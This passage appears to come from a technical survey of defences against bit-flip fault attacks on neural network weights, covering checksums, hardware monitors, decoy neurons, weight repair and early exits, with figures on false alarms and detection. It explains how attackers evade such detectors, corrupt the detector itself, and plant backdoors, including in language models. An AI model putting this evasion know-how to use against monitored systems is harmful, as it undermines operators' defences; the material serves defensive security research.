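The reasoning is that the gradient describes how the network would have to change to turn its answer back into a guess, so it says something about how the network reached that answer. For an ordinary final layer that turns its scores into probabilities in the standard way, the formula is simple:

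G = Σ|yᵢ − uᵢ| × Σ|hⱼ|,

where the hⱼ are the values entering the layer. Suppose a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. The sum over classes is 1.62. If the values entering the layer add up to 200, G is 324, which is within the range above. An attack that makes the network guess uniformly brings G down to zero, and one that inflates the incoming values tenfold raises it to 3,240. The check would catch both. But if the network becomes equally confident in the wrong class and the incoming values still add up to 200, G stays at 324 and the attack passes.

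Chen and colleagues tested for false alarms on a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and a GoogLeNet trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They also gave each network unfamiliar images, such as digits for the ResNet50 and photographs for the GoogLeNet. The table shows the share of clean inferences that raised an alarm.

| Margin e | ResNet50, test images | GoogLeNet, test images | ResNet50, unfamiliar images | GoogLeNet, unfamiliar images |
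|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00% | 0.20% | 6.93% | 6.16% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.32% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.27% | 0.00% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A margin of 1.0 removed every alarm in these tests, but the success rate of attacks on the GoogLeNet's weights rose by 8 percentage points. Margins between 0.3 and 0.6 made no difference to the attacks.

The researchers report alarms on unfamiliar images separately, as "mis-flags", because the network isn't meant to handle such images. That is reasonable for a camera on a production line, but an operator who lets the public upload pictures should count mis-flags as false alarms.

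### How false alarms add up

Even a false alarm rate of 0.2% would produce 2,000 false alarms in a million inferences on a clean model. If an attack affects 1,000 inferences out of a million and the check flags every one, the operator receives 1,000 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones, so only about a third of the alarms are real.

In general, let π be the share of inferences that come from an attacked model, d the share of those that the check flags, and f the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

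πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Attacks are rare, so their base rate π is tiny and the false-alarm rate f matters a great deal. Raising the detection rate d from 95% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real, while halving f would nearly double it.

A measured alarm rate of 0.00% doesn't guarantee that there will be no alarms in use either. Seeing none on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, or 300 alarms per million inferences. If unfamiliar inputs made up 1% of the traffic, the ResNet50 with the normal margin would raise another 132 alarms per million.

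An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for repeated alarms, because a corrupted model usually keeps misbehaving. Suppose the operator divides the traffic into blocks of 100 inferences and responds only when a block contains at least five alarms. With a 0.2% false alarm rate and independent errors, a clean model would trigger a response about once in 50 million inferences. Real errors probably come in clusters, for example when one user sends many unusual pictures, so the improvement would be smaller. A less demanding response to a single alarm is to run an exact check on the weights, if the operator has one.

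### Hardware monitors

*BARE-AI* (October 2026) puts a statistical check into the chip that runs the network. Counters record statistics on each layer's outputs, such as how many are close to zero, how widely they spread, and how far they have drifted from a stored clean profile. A classifier trained on labelled examples of clean and attacked models then decides whether the model has been attacked. The check doesn't need a second copy of the network while the system is running.

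Performance varies widely with the kind of bit that flips, as these results for floating-point weights show:

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Mantissa | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Mantissa flips are the hardest to detect, but most of them do little harm. With random flips, detection accuracy rose from 91.3% for one flip to 97.4% for eight, while the false alarm rate fell from 4.2% to 2.9%. On language models, detection accuracy ranged from 74% to 95%.

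Accuracy normally means the share of all verdicts that are correct, including those on clean models, so unlike the detection rate, it depends on the mix of clean and attacked models tested. If half of the single-flip tests used a clean model, 91.3% accuracy and a 4.2% false-alarm rate would imply a detection rate of about 87%. If 90% of the tests used attacked models, a detector that always raised an alarm would be 90% accurate.

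The false alarms are a more serious problem. The classifier checks every input, so at false-alarm rates of 2.9% to 4.2%, a million clean inferences would produce 29,000 to 42,000 alarms. These are far too many to investigate individually, so an operator would have to combine results over many inputs.

The published accuracy and hardware overhead also come from two different detectors. The accuracy is for a combination of three machine-learning models running in software on a GPU. The overhead is for a much smaller neural network designed for the chip, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 units. The small network is trained to imitate the large detector, but its accuracy could well be lower. *BARE-AI* leaves tests on real hardware to future work, along with the effect of harmless changes in the inputs. The detector averaged 94.8% on networks and datasets it hadn't been trained on.

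### How many wrong answers leave first

The detection rate does not measure how quickly a defence raises the alarm. Time to detection is the delay between the first harmful flip and the alarm, and for most operators the best unit is the number of wrong answers released in between. If a service answers 50 queries a second and checks its weights every ten minutes, an attack just after one check could affect 30,000 answers before the next, even with a detection rate of 100%.

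Ten minutes between checks gives a prepared attacker plenty of time. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepHammer can reduce a network to random guessing within 66 seconds. If the program then restarted and loaded clean weights before the next check, the check would find nothing wrong.

Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals between tests can be safe because Rowhammer is slow, and cite an experiment that took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip on a GPU. However, much of the work in such an attack is finding weak cells, which the attacker can do before touching the model. The detection delay should therefore be measured from when the victim's weights change. Tahmasivand and colleagues' main design runs the test after the model has written each reply but before the user receives it, so users receive no corrupted replies from an attack that the test can detect.

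Several exact checks work at a similar pace. Li and colleagues check weights as the processor fetches them for each inference, and *SANAI* also checks them on the way from memory. Statistical checks may need more time. If one flags a share q of an attacked model's answers, the model releases an average of (1 − q)/q answers before the first alarm, or 9 answers when q is 10%. At that rate, waiting for five alarms would mean fewer false alarms, but the operator would release about 45 unflagged answers on average.

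Without any of these checks, the operator depends on someone noticing bad answers. Early attacks on language models made that easy because the output was often gibberish. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that makes the answers less accurate but keeps the text fluent. The errors look like a language model's ordinary mistakes, so users might take a long time to suspect tampering.

### When the attacker corrupts the detector

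A detector is also made of stored numbers and program code. Damaging a stored checksum at random usually causes a false alarm, since the clean weights no longer match it. Hiding an attack is harder, because the attacker has to change the checksum to the value that matches the corrupted weights or stop the program from making the comparison. In a compiled network, stopping the comparison may take only one bit flip.

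*BITSHIELD* deals with this by making its calculation depend on a checksum of the program's own code. Suppose the calculation needs the number 0101 and the correct code checksum is 0011. The compiler stores 0101 ⊕ 0011 = 0110. At run time, the program recalculates the checksum and combines it with the stored number, giving 0101 if the code is intact. If tampering has changed the checksum to 1011, the result is 1101. The check then calculates G from wrong numbers, and G will probably fall outside its range. The compiler spreads these operations over many instructions so an attacker can't remove them with one flip. A second safeguard compares code checksums before every layer and deliberately crashes the program if they differ.

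Chen and colleagues leave the user to implement the final comparison between G and its limits, and that code also needs protection.

Other designs keep the detector somewhere Rowhammer can't reach. Li and colleagues assume that the signatures, only 5.6 KB for a ResNet-18, are stored on the processor chip. *BARE-AI* does the same with its counters and classifier, which need a few kilobytes. On-chip memory uses a different kind of cell, so hammering DRAM doesn't disturb it. Liu and colleagues simply assume that the attacker can't access the detector.

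These assumptions are sensible for an attacker who can only flip bits in ordinary memory, but much weaker for one who has taken over the host computer, as in *GPUThor*. *BARE-AI* relies on trusted firmware, the low-level software that configures the chip, and loses its extra protection if an attacker compromises that firmware. Even with the firmware intact, an attacker who controls the operating system might be able to suppress the alarm before it reaches the operator.

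## Trapping rate: counting the flips that land in decoys

A defence with decoys tries to influence where the attacker causes damage, whereas checksums and statistical checks look for damage wherever it occurs. The defence's trapping rate is the share of the attacker's bit flips that land in weights the defender has prepared as decoys, so if eight of ten flips hit decoys, the rate is 80%. Liu and colleagues use this measure in *NeuroPots*. It matters a great deal there because the defence checks and backs up only the decoy weights, so a flip anywhere else goes undetected and stays in the network.

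### What makes a weight attractive

Progressive bit search ranks bits by their gradients, and a bit's gradient is proportional to that of its weight. For a weight w that connects unit i to unit j in the next layer, the gradient is

∂L/∂w = oᵢ × eⱼ.

Here oᵢ is the activation of unit i, the value it passes on, and eⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes with the weighted sum entering unit j. If oᵢ is 2 and eⱼ is 0.3, the gradient is 0.6. Tripling the activation raises the gradient to 1.8.

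The defender can't easily control eⱼ, which depends on the rest of the network and may be positive or negative. Raising the activation is simpler, and it enlarges the gradients of all the unit's outgoing weights at once. Liu and colleagues therefore make decoys out of whole units, the honey neurons, rather than individual weights. A network also has far fewer units than weights, so the defender has less to manage.

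In a convolutional layer, the decoy is a feature map, the grid of values that one filter produces as it slides across the image. Every filter in the next layer contains some of the decoy's outgoing weights, so these weights usually spread over several memory pages. This helps against DeepHammer, which flips at most one bit per page. If all the decoy weights were in one page, they could trap only one of its flips.

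### The one-shot method

The quicker of the two ways to create decoys needs no retraining:

1. Pick a few units at random in each of several layers, leaving out any that always output zero.
2. Multiply each chosen unit's activation by γ, a number greater than 1.
3. Divide the unit's outgoing weights by γ and round them to the nearest 8-bit integers.

Apart from the rounding, this doesn't change what the next layer receives, because

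(w/γ) × (γo) = wo.

Now suppose a bit flip changes the stored weight by Δ. The next layer receives

(w/γ + Δ) × (γo) = wo + γΔo.

The same flip in an ordinary weight would add only Δo, so the error from a decoy is γ times as large. The gradient is also γ times as large, because the activation has grown and the rest of the network behaves as before. Decoys are therefore more likely to be selected in both stages of progressive bit search, the ranking by gradient and the trial flip.

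A weight stored as the integer 40 with a scale factor of 0.01 has the value 0.40. With an activation of 2, it contributes 0.80 to the next unit's sum. Flipping the top bit turns 40 into −88 and changes the contribution to −1.76, an error of 2.56. Setting γ = 2 doubles the activation to 4 and halves the stored integer to 20, so the contribution is still 0.80. The same flip then turns 20 into −108 and changes the contribution to −4.32, an error of 5.12.

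The trap works only because the decoy weights keep the same scale factor as the weights around them. If the defender had halved the scale factor instead of the integer, the clean contribution would still be 0.80, with no rounding. But a top-bit flip would change the weight by 0.64 instead of 1.28, and the error would be 2.56 again.

Rounding does some harm. Halving the integer 5 gives 2.5, which must be rounded to 2 or 3, so a contribution that should be 0.10 becomes 0.08 or 0.12. With γ = 3, a weight stored as 1 rounds down to zero, which removes the connection. Across the six networks in *NeuroPots*, the one-shot method lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

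The slower method briefly retrains the network with an extra penalty that grows with the squared difference between each decoy's activation and γ times that activation's original value. It needs training data and suitable hardware and, unlike the one-shot method, can't turn the network's inputs into decoys.

### How strong to make the decoys

Liu and colleagues suggest starting with γ at about 4 and lowering it until the loss of accuracy is acceptable and at least some decoys no longer have the highest activations in their layers. The second condition makes the decoys harder to recognise. The table lists their final settings and the average number of flips that, without repair, progressive bit search needed to reduce each network to random guessing.

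| Network | γ | Decoys per layer | Flips without decoys | Flips with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| AlexNet | 2 | 25 | 13 | 10 |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| WideResNet-28 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Decoys made five of the six networks easier to ruin. The exception, MobileNet-V2, had very weak decoys and needed only three flips even without them. Someone who counted flips and ignored repair would conclude that *NeuroPots* makes a network less secure, and they would be right if the repair step had failed.

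### Three attacks on one network

Liu and colleagues list every flip in three attacks on a VGG-16 image classifier with retrained decoys. Each attack used different example images.

| Flips | Trapped | Trapping rate | Accuracy after attack | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 77% | 10.65% | 90.31% |
| 6 | 6 | 100% | 10.72% | 91.30% |
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 10.84% | 91.34% |

The decoys made the attacks more predictable. The same three weights appear in all three attack chains, and they must be decoys because the second attack hit only decoys. In the earlier test on an ordinary ResNet-20, the three attacks had no layer in common.

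The average trapping rate depends on how it is calculated. The mean of the three rates is 79%, but the decoys trapped 22 of the 29 flips, or 76%. The gap could be wider in a larger test, because the mean gives a six-flip attack as much weight as a thirteen-flip one. Individual rates are also unstable when an attack uses few flips. DeepHammer needed an average of five flips on the ResNet-20 with decoys, so each flip in a typical attack changed the trapping rate by 20 percentage points.

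The attack with the lowest trapping rate did the least lasting damage. Four of its ten flips missed the decoys, yet after repair the network was about one percentage point more accurate than after the first attack, where three of thirteen missed. Trapping rate counts every flip equally, regardless of how much harm it does. Liu and colleagues attribute the good recovery to the order of the flips. The search chooses each flip to build on the earlier ones, so undoing the first few makes the rest much less harmful.

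In all three attacks, the first three flips landed in decoys, but only 13 of the 20 later flips (65%) did. The trapping rate probably falls as the fault budget grows, so two papers that stop their attacks at different points could report different rates for the same defence. An attacker could also lower the rate by adding harmless flips elsewhere. Reporting the trapping rate after each flip, or the share of the damage that the trapped flips caused, would be more informative.

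### More decoys and wider spacing

On ResNet-20, Liu and colleagues varied one setting at a time. A larger γ raised the trapping rate for most attacks, but lowered it for an attacker who deliberately avoided the most active units. More decoys per layer raised the rate for every attack they tried, but required more storage.

They also spread a fixed total of 20 decoys over 2 to 14 layers. Spreading them more widely usually helped. But beyond about ten layers, some layers had only one decoy, and the attacker who avoided active units could attack those layers freely. The researchers therefore recommend at least two decoys in each chosen layer.

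Memory page size made little difference. In a separate test with DeepHammer, the average trapping rate was 72.3% with 4 KB pages and 68.9% with 64 KB pages, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between attacks in each case. Both rates are far higher than chance. The backup of decoy weights took up at most 1.3% of any network's size, so random bit flips would hit decoys about 1% of the time or less.

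Liu and colleagues also tried using the most active units in ResNet-20 as decoys without changing them. With the same number per layer, these trapped far fewer flips, because a unit that is very active for one batch of images may be much less active for another and so doesn't reliably attract the search. Watching randomly chosen units was even less effective. The defender had to watch at least half of all units to detect 90% of attacks, whereas watching the modified decoys, only 2.8% of units, was enough to detect every attack.

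An attacker's flips should land in decoys more often if the network's natural weak points are made less sensitive. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) combined *NeuroPots* with a training method that makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. On a ResNet-50 with 150 decoys, this raised the number of flips needed to lower accuracy by more than 10% from 17 to 31. With only 30 decoys, an attacker needed 16 flips to do the same damage to the specially trained network, about as many as for the ordinarily trained network with 150 decoys.

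The experiment counted the flips an attack needed, not the flips that landed in decoys, so it doesn't directly show better trapping. The training method had a similar effect without any decoys, in a test where reducing a ResNet-50 to random guessing took 29 flips instead of 11. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the training method making the network sturdier.

### When the attacker searches differently

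The attacker's goal can change the trapping rate even if the search procedure stays much the same. In *Crossfire*, Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) tested *NeuroPots* on graph neural networks that predicted the properties of molecules from their structure. They measured the share of flips each defence detected in attacks of 5 to 55 flips. *NeuroPots* detects only flips in decoys, so its detected share is in effect the trapping rate.

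Against ordinary progressive bit search, *NeuroPots* detected between 55% and 93% of flips on the six datasets, averaging 79%. The researchers then tried an attack designed for graph networks, which selects inputs that the network distinguishes well and uses the same kind of search to find flips that make their outputs as similar as possible. The share of flips detected fell to between 37% and 60%, averaging 46%. Nearly every attack still hit at least one decoy, so the detection rate per attacked model remained at 99% or higher.

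A likely reason is that the decoys control only one of the two factors in the gradient. They raise the activation oᵢ, but a new goal changes eⱼ, which may make other weights more attractive. The experiment may also understate what *NeuroPots* can do, because Kummer and colleagues tried values of γ only up to 2, while Liu and colleagues used 3 for most of their networks.

Kummer and colleagues criticise *NeuroPots* for choosing decoys at random and giving them all the same γ. Their own defence, *Crossfire*, picks the units whose weights have the largest gradients and scales each one separately. It detected 89% to 99% of flips in the harder attack. This isn't a trapping rate, because *Crossfire* also keeps hashes for every row and column of weights and so can detect flips that miss the decoys.

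Trapping rate has no meaning for a defence without decoys, so it can't be used to rank *NeuroPots* against a checksum scheme. Counting every weight that a checksum covers as a decoy wouldn't help, because a defence that checked all the weights would automatically score 100%. The two kinds of defence can instead be compared by the share of flips they detect. In the same experiments, *RADAR* detected an average of 82% of flips in the graph-specific attack, compared with 46% for *NeuroPots*.

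Some attackers don't use gradients. Abumandour and colleagues' CoarseHammer doesn't aim at decoy weights, so its trapping rate would presumably be close to zero. The attack in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* flips sign bits and needs neither example inputs nor a step-by-step search. The paper reports that the attack fully or largely bypassed the representative defences it was tested against. An attacker who looked for large weights might also avoid one-shot decoys by accident, since dividing by γ makes the decoy weights smaller.

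### Honeypots for adversarial inputs

The idea behind *NeuroPots* was tried earlier against adversarial inputs, such as images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to respond to secret patterns of small squares, which they called trapdoors. Adding the "stop sign" pattern to any picture would make the classifier label it "stop sign". An attacker searching for a small change with the same effect would tend to find one that affected the network in a similar way to the trapdoor.

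The defender records the average activations that a trapdoor produces in a late layer as its signature. If a new input's activations point in nearly the same direction, the detector rejects it. With trapdoors for every label, the defence detected at least 94% of adversarial inputs from six standard attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Detection here is almost the same as trapping, because the detector flags only inputs that resemble a trapdoor.

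Shan and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, an input resembling the trapdoor is very likely to fool the classifier. They noted that this doesn't prove attackers will always follow the trapdoor. *NeuroPots* has the same gap, because the formula with γ explains why decoys are attractive but doesn't rule out a good attack that avoids them.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, found such attacks on the basic version of the trapdoor defence in two and a half hours. He began by searching for inputs that maximised

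misclassification loss − λ × similarity to the signature,

where λ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and avoiding the detector. He measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This first attack lowered it to 0.46.

Shan and colleagues had already tried the same formula without success, and Carlini couldn't explain the difference. But λ had to be set carefully. Carlini found that 5 was too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8.

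His second attack did not need this balance. When the input already fooled the classifier, he changed it to look less like the trapdoor. Otherwise, he pushed it towards a wrong label, but only in directions that would not make it easier to detect. The detector's AUC fell to 0.02, and at a 10% false alarm rate it caught none of the adversarial inputs.

Carlini didn't need to know the signature to avoid it. Ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor, so he could run many of them and average the activations they produced to estimate the signature. A trap that catches more ordinary attacks makes this estimate more accurate.

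The break was partial because Shan and colleagues then changed the defence to compute the signature from a random subset of units and use several trapdoors per label. On handwritten digits, using only 5% of the units cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) later overcame this protection in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. They refined the second attack and tested it on the defence with randomised units, using CIFAR-10 images. At a false alarm rate of 5%, every attack produced the intended wrong label and escaped detection, whereas the original evaluation had reported a 2% success rate. Even when the detector was set to reject half of all clean images, more than 90% of attacks succeeded.

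Carlini says his methods were simple modifications of well-known ones. A defence that fails against a routine method may never have been tested against a properly tuned attack, even if its designers tried that method. Shan and colleagues drew a similar lesson and called for more rigorous attacks aimed at the specific defence. A trapping rate measured with standard progressive bit search should therefore be treated as applying only to that search until skilled outsiders have tried to avoid the decoys.

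The break doesn't transfer directly to *NeuroPots*. Someone attacking an input can adjust thousands of pixels slightly and try again with little effort, while a weight-fault attacker must choose whole bits and find memory cells that will flip them. But the weight-fault attacker can search in software before touching the victim's memory. Three searches on VGG-16 each found the same three decoy weights, so repeated searches could reveal which units to avoid. Liu and colleagues tested attackers who try this, but all of them still chose their flips by gradient.

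## Mitigation success: what counts as undoing the harm

A high trapping rate doesn't guarantee that users get a working model back. That depends on what the defence does next, which researchers usually call mitigation, a word they use for at least five different results. All the examples below except the backdoor assume an image classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 10% after ten flips.

| Result | Example | What the user is left with |
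|---|---|---|
| Restored accuracy | A repair brings accuracy back to 89% | A model that works almost as before, although some flips may remain |
| Lower attack success rate | A backdoor works on 20% of triggered inputs instead of 90% | A corrupted model that the attacker can still sometimes control |
| More flips needed | The attacker needs 40 flips instead of ten | A usable model if the attacker can't manage 40 flips, a ruined one otherwise |
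| Limited damage | The same ten flips reduce accuracy only to 80% | A somewhat worse model, often with no sign of an attack |
| Halt | The program stops when a check fails | No wrong answers after the halt, but no right ones either |

These results aren't interchangeable. Raising the number of flips an attack needs from 10 to 40 is very useful against an attacker who can make 20, but it doesn't stop one who can make 50.

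Halting the system protects its outputs but still lets the attacker cause an outage. *RADAR* (Li et al.) describes how an operator can respond to an alarm by stopping the system, downloading clean weights, or switching to a second system, and notes that this can cause long delays. The attacker may also strike again. If reloading takes five minutes and the attacker ruins the model 66 seconds after every restart, the time DeepHammer needed, the service runs only 18% of the time.

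A hospital may prefer no reading of a scan to a wrong one, while a self-driving car in motion needs some answer. Evaluations should therefore report halts separately, along with how long service takes to resume. In their tests of *BITSHIELD*, Chen and colleagues instead count an attack that crashes the program as a failed attack, which is reasonable only if the attacker didn't want an outage.

### Zeroing the damaged weights

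*RADAR* avoids the delay by repairing the model immediately. When the signature of a group of weights changes, the defence sets every weight in that group to zero.

In the earlier group of 5, −3, 12 and 7, flipping the top bit of the 5 causes an error of 128. Zeroing the group removes that error but introduces four smaller ones, of 5, 3, 12 and 7. Zeroing usually helps because most weights are close to zero, including most of those that progressive bit search chooses. In 100 attacks on a ResNet-20, 844 of the 1,000 flips hit weights between −32 and 32.

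The table shows the accuracy after repair. The groups contained 128, 256 or 512 weights in ResNet-18, and 8, 16 or 32 in the much smaller ResNet-20.

| Network and clean accuracy | Flips | After attack | Small groups | Medium groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 69.79% | 5 | 5.66% | 67.51% | 66.15% | 62.87% |
| ResNet-18, 69.79% | 10 | 0.18% | 66.33% | 64.96% | 60.69% |
| ResNet-20, 90.15% | 5 | 40.72% | 85.64% | 83.72% | 73.35% |
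| ResNet-20, 90.15% | 10 | 18.01% | 81.07% | 77.96% | 61.32% |

Larger groups need fewer stored signatures but lose more healthy weights for each flip detected. Some of the remaining accuracy loss also comes from flips that the check missed. Li and colleagues say in their abstract that the repair restores ResNet-18 to above 69% accuracy after ten flips, but the best result in their table is 66.33%. With the large groups, which need only 5.6 KB of signatures, accuracy is 60.69%.

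Zeroing weights can do more harm than the faults when damage is widespread. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random weight bits in four language models at a rate of 300 per million. They counted a model as failed if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, exceeded 100. Over 1,000 trials per model, the undefended models failed at most 3.4% of the time, while those defended with *RADAR* failed every time. At this fault rate, about a quarter of all groups of 512 weights would have a changed signature, and *RADAR* would set every weight in those groups to zero.

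This fault rate is more than six times the highest rate Lin and colleagues measured on GPUs, so the result doesn't apply to an attacker with ten flips. Even so, anyone who relies on zeroing should limit how much of the model it can erase before the system reloads a clean copy.

A finer check zeroes fewer healthy weights. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes an earlier method for image models that replaces the lowest bit of every weight with a parity bit, chosen so that the weight has an even number of 1s. A single flip makes that number odd, so the defence can identify the corrupted weight and zero only that weight.

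### Restoring weights from a clean copy

A golden copy allows an exact repair. In *NeuroPots*, when the checksum of a filter (a small block of weights) changes, the defence uses the copy to restore the decoy weights in that filter to their clean values. The decoys remain in place, so the repaired model is ready for another attack.

The VGG-16 network in the earlier attacks had an accuracy of 92.07% originally and 91.3% after retraining with decoys. The repair completely undid the attack in which every flip hit a decoy. After the 13-flip attack, the repaired network's accuracy was still 1.76 percentage points below the original. Retraining with decoys accounted for 0.77 points of that loss, and the unrepaired flips accounted for the other 0.99.

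A golden copy is harder to use with a large language model. Karamat and colleagues note that storage and network speeds limit how quickly an operator can reload the copy, and that the copy itself may be damaged. Their method first compares the activations of the clean and corrupted models to find the faulty block (a group of layers). It then uses hashes to find the changed weights and restores only those.

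They also propose a repair for operators who have no clean copy. Each block adds its result to the values passing through the model:

h_out = h_in + α × F(h_in).

Here F is the block's calculation and α is normally 1. For each block, the operator tries eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 and adds up the sizes of the resulting changes in the loss. A block with an unusually high total is probably corrupted, so the operator reduces its influence. This limits the damage without undoing it, because the block's healthy weights lose influence too. The test could also miss a backdoor that has no effect on ordinary text.

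### How much damage the 3-point test allows

Liu and colleagues count a repair as successful if the model's accuracy is less than 3 percentage points below that of the original network without decoys. The decoys' own cost therefore uses up part of the allowance. These are the figures for the one-shot method:

| Network | Original accuracy | With decoys | Allowance left for damage |
|---|---|---|---|
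| ResNet-20 | 90.34% | 90.24% | 2.90 points |
| VGG-16 | 92.07% | 91.82% | 2.75 points |
| WideResNet-28 | 97.73% | 97.12% | 2.39 points |
| AlexNet | 57.47% | 56.04% | 1.57 points |
| ResNet-34 | 72.56% | 71.05% | 1.49 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.89% | 69.96% | 1.07 points |

A repair that left 2 points of damage would pass on ResNet-20, VGG-16 and WideResNet-28 but fail on the other three. Comparing the repaired network with the original makes sense for users, who are affected by both the decoys and the attack. To judge the repair itself, researchers should also compare the repaired network with an undamaged one that has the decoys.

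The effect of losing 3 points of accuracy also depends on the model's original error rate. WideResNet-28, which recognises spoken commands, is wrong 2.27% of the time, so losing 3 points would more than double its errors. AlexNet is already wrong on 42.5% of images, so the same loss would increase its errors by only 7%.

A pass-or-fail test also doesn't show how close a repair came to the original accuracy. After ten flips, *RADAR* with small groups raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.18% to 66.33%, 3.46 points below the original. The test would count this as a failure, the same as a repair that recovered nothing. Papers should report the recovered accuracy for each attack, or at least its spread, alongside the success rate.

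### When accuracy barely registers the attack

The 3-point test has a more serious problem with targeted attacks. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) presents attacks that make a classifier label images of one class as another. In the stealthy version, the search also tries to keep all other images correctly labelled.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes with 50 validation images each, so misclassifying every image in one class lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the network originally got 70% of that class right, the drop is 0.07 points. MobileNet-V2 with decoys could lose ten classes this way and still pass the 3-point test. A perfectly stealthy attack would therefore count as mitigated even if the defence did nothing. The test is much more useful on CIFAR-10, where losing one of the ten classes lowers accuracy by about 9 points.

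By this reasoning, *NeuroPots* should have had a mitigation success rate of 100% against stealthy attacks on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues instead report 90% for AlexNet, 92% for ResNet-34 and 80% for MobileNet-V2. If they applied the test as stated, ten of the 50 repaired MobileNet-V2 models were still at least 3 points below the original, and the decoys can account for at most 2 of those points.

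The attacks probably damaged other classes as well. Rakin and colleagues used 27 bit flips to make a ResNet-18 label every hen as a goose, but this also cut the network's overall accuracy from about 70% to 59.35%. That drop is roughly 100 times what mislabelling hens alone would cause. If the attacks on *NeuroPots* had similar side effects, many unrepaired models would have failed the test, so the reported rates would reflect some real repair.

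But repairing the side effects doesn't necessarily undo the attack. A model could recover its overall accuracy and still label every hen as a goose. Liu and colleagues report neither the accuracy after the targeted attacks nor how well the repaired models recognised the attacked class. They describe only one test, though they may have used another for these attacks, so it is unclear how many of the "mitigated" models still did what the attacker wanted.

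Accuracy is even less informative when the attacker targets a single input. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) presents such an attack, TA-LBF, and gives the example of making a face recognition system misidentify one picture, which may not be in the test set.

### Letting inputs leave early

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Aegis*, measure whether targeted attacks achieve their goal. Their defence doesn't repair any weights. It makes the flipped bits less likely to affect the answer, as follows:

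1. The defender attaches small classifiers to the network's hidden layers, so that an input can get its label there without passing through the rest of the network. Only the new classifiers need training, and the original weights stay the same.
2. For each input, the program picks three to five of these exits at random. The final layer counts as an exit too.
3. The input leaves at the first chosen exit whose confidence in its answer is high enough, usually above 90% or 95%. If none qualifies, the program uses the last chosen exit.

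An attack that corrupts only the final layer doesn't affect inputs that exit the network before reaching that layer. Bit flips in earlier layers can still affect later exits, so the defender also trains the small classifiers at the exits to cope with damage. The training uses outputs from both the clean network and a copy in which the defender has flipped sensitive bits.

Wang and colleagues tested two networks on four image datasets, allowing up to 50 flips. The table gives average attack success rates over the eight combinations. The middle column shows an older early-exit design without the random choice or the extra training.

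| Attack | No defence | Ordinary early exits | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT, a backdoor in the final layer | 80% | 38% | 17% |
| TA-LBF, aimed at single images | 81% | 26% | 10% |
| ProFlip, a backdoor in any layer | 88% | 53% | 22% |

The defence lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 2 percentage points. The researchers also used Rowhammer to make ten bit flips on a real computer. The resulting TBT backdoor had a success rate of 77.8% on an ordinary network and 2.0% on one with *Aegis*. Attackers who know about the exits succeed more often.

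For the two backdoors, these rates are shares of triggered images. A backdoor that works 20% of the time can still be dangerous, because the attacker may be able to try again. The exits change at random, so an image that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time. Repeated attempts with the same image are probably not independent, so the real figure may be lower.

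Wang and colleagues say they aim to make attacks harder, not to prevent them completely. When they allowed 500 flips on a VGG-16, ProFlip's success rate rose to 58.3%. They also counted the flips needed to reduce networks to random guessing. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the number rose from 7 to 269 for a ResNet-32 but only from 39 to 79 for a VGG-16. Against CoarseHammer, it barely rose. The increase for one network and attack is evidently a poor guide to the increase for others.

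A defence against one attack goal can make another easier to achieve. Earlier researchers limited a network's weights to −1 and +1, which multiplied the number of bit flips needed to ruin it by 40 to 300. But Wang and colleagues found that such a network was easier to backdoor. The TBT attack needed 50 flips to reach about the same success rate as it did with 206 on the ordinary version.

### Rotated Robustness: less damage from each flip

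Liu and Chen's defence for language models, published in March 2026, needs no retraining. It addresses the uneven size of the values entering each layer. In OPT-125M, a small language model, one input channel reached about 6 while neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight is multiplied by that weight's input, so a flip in a weight on the large channel can do about 30 times as much damage as the same flip on a neighbouring channel.

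The defence spreads large values over many channels. If X contains the incoming values, W the weights and Q a rotation, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

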